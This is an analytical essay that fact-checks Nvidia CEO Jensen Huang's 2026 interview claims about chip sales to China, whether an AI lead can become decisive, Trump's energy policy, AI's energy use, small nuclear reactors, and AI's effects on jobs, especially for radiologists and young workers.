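In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued with Huang about chip sales for over half an hour. Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, but he made a serious case. In The Transcript Desk's edited version, *Jensen Huang*, he starts with Chinese AI developers' own reports that a lack of computing power holds them back. Export controls deny China the machines that print the finest circuits. By some estimates, China can therefore produce about a tenth as much computing power as the US.

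Patel argued that American labs therefore reach dangerous abilities first and have time to prepare for them. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software, which Anthropic held back so that companies could patch their systems. The number of chips also matters once a model exists, because an attacker who can run a million copies is more dangerous than one who can run a thousand. Patel's argument is that every additional chip helps China, so it doesn't require a threshold at which China suddenly has enough.

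Huang answered that China already had enough computing power. He said AI work divides easily among many chips, so a country with abundant energy can use more of the weaker ones, and clever algorithms make up some of the difference. To deal with cyberattacks, he wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what nobody should use AI for. He was more afraid of losing developers. If the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, he said, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation." Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold to China for years without locking customers in, and that American labs already run their models on several makes of chip. Huang replied that people can't switch computing platforms as easily as they switch cars.

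The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, went through the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. His best point is that Nvidia already sells every chip it can make, so a chip that goes to China is one that an American customer doesn't get. Huang said in May 2026 that even old chips were rising in price, which suggests the shortage continued. The January terms should prevent sales to China from reducing American supply, but only if officials enforce them.

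Mowshowitz also doubted that sales could keep China dependent on Nvidia. He argued that Beijing wants to make its own chips and would block Nvidia's sales whenever they threatened Huawei's. China's treatment of the H200 fits this prediction fairly well. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers could use the American chips to design better Chinese ones. He asked how anyone would verify an agreement on cyberattacks, particularly when Chinese labs publish models that North Korea can download.

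Patel accused Huang of contradicting himself by saying both that China has all the chips it needs and that it matters whether Nvidia sells it more. This is a little unfair, because China could have enough computing power for a serious cyberattack and still prefer better chips for everything else. But then Huang can't say that the sales would make no difference to what China can do, and Patel was asking him to admit that this difference is a drawback of selling.

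### Whether a lead can become decisive

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a lead in computing power could leave other countries unable to catch up or defend themselves. This could happen if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. The country with the most chips would then improve its models fastest, and the better models would widen its lead.

Huang told Rogan that AI had become 100 times more capable in two years, and told CSIS that American models were about six months ahead. Six months is a quarter of two years, so on those figures the American lead is 100^(1/4), or roughly threefold. If progress became ten times faster, the same six months would mean a lead of 100^(2.5), or a factor of 100,000. Nobody can measure capability this neatly, but the calculation shows why gradual progress doesn't guarantee that rivals stay close, since a six-month lag is a small gap only while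 six months of progress is modest.

If a lead can become decisive, selling advanced chips to the main rival is a mistake at almost any price, and renting them out through a data centre in another country is just as bad. The race also becomes more dangerous for everyone, because each side has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If a lead can't become decisive, AI chips are more like other valuable goods with military uses, so delaying China by some months is worth less, and Nvidia's revenue and its hold on developers matter more. Controls could still be worthwhile because they allow a few weeks to patch software, or because chips are scarce.

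Huang's claim that leadership is vital fits well enough with a race that has no finish line, since a country can benefit every year from being ahead without ever winning outright, as the US did with electricity. His view of his own industry is harder to reconcile with such a race. He told CSIS that whoever arrives first with a platform becomes "sticky", and he warned Patel about losing a market for the long term. So he expects early leads to last in chips and the software that runs on them, but not in AI itself. The difference may be justified, since changing platforms means rewriting a lot of code, but he didn't tell Rogan why an early lead in AI wouldn't last too.

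The estimates Patel cited go against Huang's claim that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In The Transcript Desk's version, Patel put Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half of the H200's performance. Huang replied that the Chinese could use twice as many, and that Huawei had shipped millions. But if China can produce only a tenth as much total computing power as the US, it doesn't yet have enough chips to compensate. Even at the growth rates Huang gave CSIS, getting enough would take about five years.

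According to Patel, the developers who complained of a chip shortage included DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They have an interest in asking for more chips, but their complaints would be hard to explain if China already had plenty.

Huang's warning about Huawei has held up better. DeepSeek has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, a step towards the outcome he had called horrible. Export controls probably hastened this, although Beijing wanted it anyway. But it also weakens his case for selling to China, because it suggests Nvidia's platform may be easier to leave than he told Patel.

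## Energy supply and jobs

Huang regarded energy as one of China's advantages, and on the podcast he thanked President Trump mainly for a bigger American supply. He took Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to mean that industry can't grow unless the energy supply does. Stoll quotes him in *Nvidia CEO Says Trump’s Energy Policy Saved American AI* as saying that the policy had "saved the AI industry" and that without it nobody could build "factories for AI", his name for data centres. The White House's Rapid Response account promoted the remark on X.

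Huang had said much the same before. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Trump 'America's unique advantage'* quotes him complaining that energy production "was vilified" for years. When Huang praised Trump's energy secretary that autumn, Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen called the praise a business decision. DeSmog's *Nvidia CEO Praises Trump Energy Chief* (2025) quotes Slocum as saying that Nvidia had a "significant financial interest at stake" because the White House was taking charge of AI policy.

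### Whether Trump's energy policy saved AI

Huang is right that data centres need a lot of new electricity. But the AI building boom started well before Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's annual data-centre sales rose from $15 billion to $115 billion over the two financial years ending 26 January 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI was running its first giant computer in Memphis in 2024, and builders broke ground that year on the Texas site that OpenAI now uses. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, a brief for the Environmental Defense Fund, note that electric utilities have raised their demand forecasts every year since 2021.

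Most new power capacity doesn't involve drilling either. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, counts 53 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, the most since 2002. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Solar farms made up 27.2 gigawatts of this and batteries 15, together about four fifths of the total (EIA, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026). Gearino (2026) reports in *So Much Solar* that the country added 11.5 gigawatts of solar, 8.2 of batteries, 5.5 of onshore wind and only 2.7 of gas in the first half of 2026.

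Huang's claim is wrong even after accounting for the fact that capacity figures overstate the contribution of solar, which produces nothing at night, and batteries, which only store power generated elsewhere. Developers planned to add 43.4 gigawatts of solar and 6.3 gigawatts of gas in 2026. Solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output, so the new ones would average about 10 gigawatts, more than the new gas plants could produce even if they ran constantly. Developers don't always meet their plans, however. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025) reported that they expected to add 64 gigawatts in 2025, but they added less.

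Trump's policies have mostly made these projects harder. His 2025 budget law ended tax credits for wind and solar early, and Taylor and Reolfi report that his administration also blocked permits on federal land, halted offshore wind farms and banned imported solar inverters, though courts have reversed some of these actions. The advocacy group Climate Power made this case before the podcast, in *Trump Lies About “Unleashing All Forms of Energy” to Power AI*. The plants opened anyway because they had been in development for years, as Gearino (2025) explains in *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot*.

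The best defence of Huang is that old plants matter too. Gas still makes up 42 percent of installed capacity, according to pv magazine's *US adds 26.6 GW of solar in 2025 as renewables dominate* (2026). Owners retired less than one gigawatt of coal capacity in 2025, the least since 2009, partly because federal orders kept some plants open. Coal generation rose about 13 percent that year, while demand rose 2.8 percent, according to federal data summarised by Particle News. So Trump's policies probably helped keep some data centres powered. But generation from gas, the fuel that drilling supplies to power plants, fell 3.3 percent.

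Huang's claim may look better by 2030. Taylor and Reolfi find that the gas plants now planned would produce about as much electricity as the planned solar and wind farms, though a shortage of turbines could delay them. But plans for fossil fuel plants began to rebound in 2022, under President Biden. The EIA still expects renewables to meet most of the growth in demand in the near future, as Walton (2026) reports in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*. Trump's policy may have helped the AI industry slightly, but Huang is wrong to say it "saved" the industry.

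### A bottleneck that becomes negligible

About an hour into the episode, Huang agreed with Rogan that energy is "the bottleneck" for AI today, but he also said that in ten years, the energy AI needs would be "minuscule, utterly minuscule" for most people.

Huang reasoned that computers keep getting more efficient. According to the episode summary *Joe Rogan Experience #2422*, he said that computing performance had risen 100,000-fold in a decade. He credited Nvidia's accelerated computing and asked Rogan to imagine a car whose fuel use had fallen by as much. He also argued that most people won't need the newest AI, since phones will run older models that are good enough for nearly everything, and that poorer countries will benefit without building huge data centres.

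A 100,000-fold gain in computing efficiency over ten years is 100,000^(1/10), or about 3.2-fold a year. Total energy use is the amount of computing divided by its efficiency, so it still rises if demand for computing grows faster than that. If demand grew fourfold a year, it would be about a million times larger after a decade, and energy use would be about ten times larger. If demand tripled each year, energy use would fall by about 40 percent over the decade.

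The 100,000 figure is also too high if it refers to energy efficiency, because much of the gain came from building bigger machines. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system from the end of 2024, does about 1,000 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the original DGX-1 but draws nearly 40 times as much power. The energy for each calculation therefore fell about 28-fold in eight years, or 1.5-fold a year. Switching to less precise 4-bit arithmetic raises the gain to about 110-fold. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, AI's energy use rises whenever demand for computing grows by more than half in a year, and demand has been growing much faster than that.

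Better software also helps, and the evidence supports Huang on this point. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. A hundred such questions a day would use less than a thousandth of an average American household's electricity. An agent that works on a programming task for hours uses far more, and people increasingly use AI that way.

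The International Energy Agency's forecasts show how both of Huang's claims could be true. In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global electricity use, and expected them to use 945 by 2030, just under 3 percent. Spread over everyone on Earth, the 2030 figure is about 110 kilowatt-hours each, a nearly negligible amount equivalent to leaving a bright LED bulb on all year. But data centres cluster in a few places, where the demand on the local grid can be much greater than the global average suggests.

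### Small reactors by 2032

Huang expected technology companies to generate some of their own power. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Reveals AI's Biggest Problem, And It Is Not Chips* quotes him as saying "I think in the next six, seven years" there would be "a whole bunch of small nuclear reactors." He meant small modular reactors, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts and are designed to be built largely in factories. The reactors would stand beside data centres and reduce the load on the grid, and their owners would sell it surplus power.

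Huang's forecast runs to the end of 2032. The developer Kairos Power aims to have its first reactor for Google ready by 2030, but it will produce only 50 megawatts. Builders in Ontario have started on the first of four 300-megawatt reactors and aim to finish it in 2030. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, plans a reactor of the same design for the early 2030s. Taylor and Reolfi's count of planned American projects includes 2.2 gigawatts of nuclear power due in 2032, which could be seven small reactors or two large conventional ones.

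North America could plausibly have a handful of small reactors by Huang's date if most projects stay on schedule, but nuclear projects seldom do. The last two large American reactors opened about seven years late, and in 2023 NuScale cancelled the country's first planned small modular plant after its costs rose. Huang's "whole bunch" looks optimistic, and none of these reactors will ease the bottleneck much before 2030.

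### Task and purpose

Rogan raised the subject of jobs by citing Musk's prediction that AI will produce so much wealth that nobody has to work and everyone gets a "universal high income". Rogan found this comforting but doubted that it suited human nature. Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan thinks humans may struggle if AI does all our work* quotes him as saying that many people's "entire identity" is what they do. He imagined a mechanic called Mike who loves being the best in town, and wondered what would happen to Mike once a machine was better.

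Huang answered with the example of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make them unnecessary within five years. Huang said AI did spread through the field, yet the number of radiologists grew. He explained this by separating a job's tasks from its purpose. Studying the image is "simply a task in service of diagnosing the disease," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him in *Nvidia’s CEO says AI adoption will be gradual*. With AI, a radiologist can study more scans, and more complicated ones, so the hospital treats more patients, earns more money and hires more radiologists.

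Huang placed Hinton's forecast about five years before the podcast, but OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts* correctly dates it to 2016. Hinton said then that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* objects to the usual story of a confident prediction that failed. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. His career advice was bad either way, because a student who ignored it would have finished training in the early 2020s, when there was a shortage of radiologists.

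The number of American radiologists has risen 17 percent since 2016, and their average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*. After inflation, that is a raise of about a fifth. Vacancies are near a record high. Workloads have grown too, at least in Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists found that demand for CT and MRI scans rose 8 percent in 2024 while the number of radiologists rose less than 5 percent.

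These figures refute the idea that AI would quickly empty the profession. Huang suggested that AI caused the hiring, but the figures don't show this. Other causes could be that populations are ageing and that emergency doctors order scans more readily than they used to. Huang also overstated how many radiologists use AI. He said nearly all of them do, but just under half of respondents to a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey did.

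### When efficiency creates work, and when it doesn't

Huang's mechanism makes economic sense. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa et al., 2013) found that radiologists at Vancouver hospitals spent only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI halves the reading time and the other work grows in step with the number of scans, each scan will take 82 percent as much of a radiologist's time as before. Hospitals would then need the same number of radiologists if scans increased by 22 percent, and more if scans increased faster. Even if reading took no time, a 56 percent increase in scans would keep all the radiologists employed. Shorter waits and cheaper scans could plausibly produce increases like these over some years.

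The mechanism fails if people don't want much more of the product. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent are now, because machines greatly increased harvests and people can only eat so much. It also fails if AI learns to do the other 64 percent, or if hospitals no longer need a doctor to sign the report. Radiologists have strong protection against this because regulators, insurers and malpractice lawyers all expect a human to be responsible, while translators and illustrators have almost none.

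A deeper problem is that a job's purpose can also be a task. Diagnosis, for example, takes a scan and a patient's history as inputs and produces the name of a disease as output. Huang later told Rogan that neural networks can learn almost anything with inputs and outputs, which would seem to include diagnosis. He needs to explain why the purpose of a job is harder to automate than its parts, and he didn't do so in the interview.

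The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, writes that he knows of no task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the profession keeps growing. He suspects the reason is that jobs are more than bundles of tasks, and that people easily miss this in jobs other than their own. If he is right, Huang's conclusion about radiologists is sound, but nobody can use a count of tasks to predict which profession AI will affect next.

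Huang conceded that some jobs will disappear. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told Rogan. He thought self-driving cars would replace some chauffeurs, while others would keep their jobs because they also protect or look after their passengers. Rude Vulture's *Nvidia CEO argues AI is potentially creating more jobs rather than fewer* recounts this example. Rogan pointed out that a great many people have jobs like chopping vegetables. Huang replied that robots would create new industries, with work for technicians, mechanics and even tailors, because "I want my robot to look different than your robot."

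Rogan then asked whether robots wouldn't end up making the robot clothes. "Eventually," Huang said. "And then there'll be something else."

This has been a good bet for two centuries. But the new jobs went to people because no machine could do them, and Rogan was asking about machines that can. Fortune (2025) reports that Huang had named a different condition to CNN that July: "if the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss." The world probably won't run out of ideas, but an endless supply of them guarantees only that there will be plenty of work, not that employers will pay people to do it.

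### Basic income and abundance

Rogan also asked about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, which Musk thinks will become necessary. According to Wallstreetcn's translated transcript, Huang said this forecast conflicts with the forecast of abundance. Either everyone becomes wealthy and nobody needs the payment, or people are poor and need it. By wealth he meant plentiful resources more than money, much as information was once a luxury and is now nearly free. He thought the outcome might fall between the two and said the distant future was hard to discuss.

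The two forecasts don't really conflict, because abundance describes how much a society produces and basic income is one way of sharing it. If a few people own the AI that does most of the work, a country can be very rich while many of its citizens have nothing to sell. Musk's universal high income assumes both abundance and sharing. Huang's answer works better if AI makes nearly everything as cheap as information, though some things, such as flats in Manhattan, would still be scarce.

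In June 2026, Huang was sceptical of giving the public a stake in AI companies, telling Fortune that Americans already have one through shares, taxes and jobs. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of those shares, according to Federal Reserve figures. In August he accepted higher taxes on the very rich but rejected Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots and AI use (Fortune, 2026). Gates wanted the tax to slightly slow the replacement of workers and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

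### Young workers in 2026

The most pessimistic forecasts of job losses from AI have softened since the podcast. In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. He has since walked that back, and OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer expects a "jobs apocalypse," according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) is based on a July interview in which Huang dismissed the idea that AI would destroy half of American jobs.

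Studies of actual employment mostly support Huang on total jobs, but their findings for young workers are less reassuring. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

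Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy or some other common cause. This is reason for caution about the American and French results, because interest rates were also rising in late 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Still, a general slump should affect exposed and unexposed jobs about equally, and exposed jobs fared worse in the US and France. AI is probably responsible for some of that gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

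Huang's distinction between a job's tasks and its purpose suggests why young workers would suffer first. Beginners mostly do tasks, such as drafting routine contracts or fixing small bugs, while senior staff are responsible for the purpose. A firm that gives those tasks to AI can keep all its senior staff and hire fewer beginners. Total employment then barely changes for years, but fewer people get the practice they need to become senior. Hospitals can avoid this because trainee radiologists must read thousands of scans under supervision even if AI could read them faster, but few law firms or software companies have a similar requirement.
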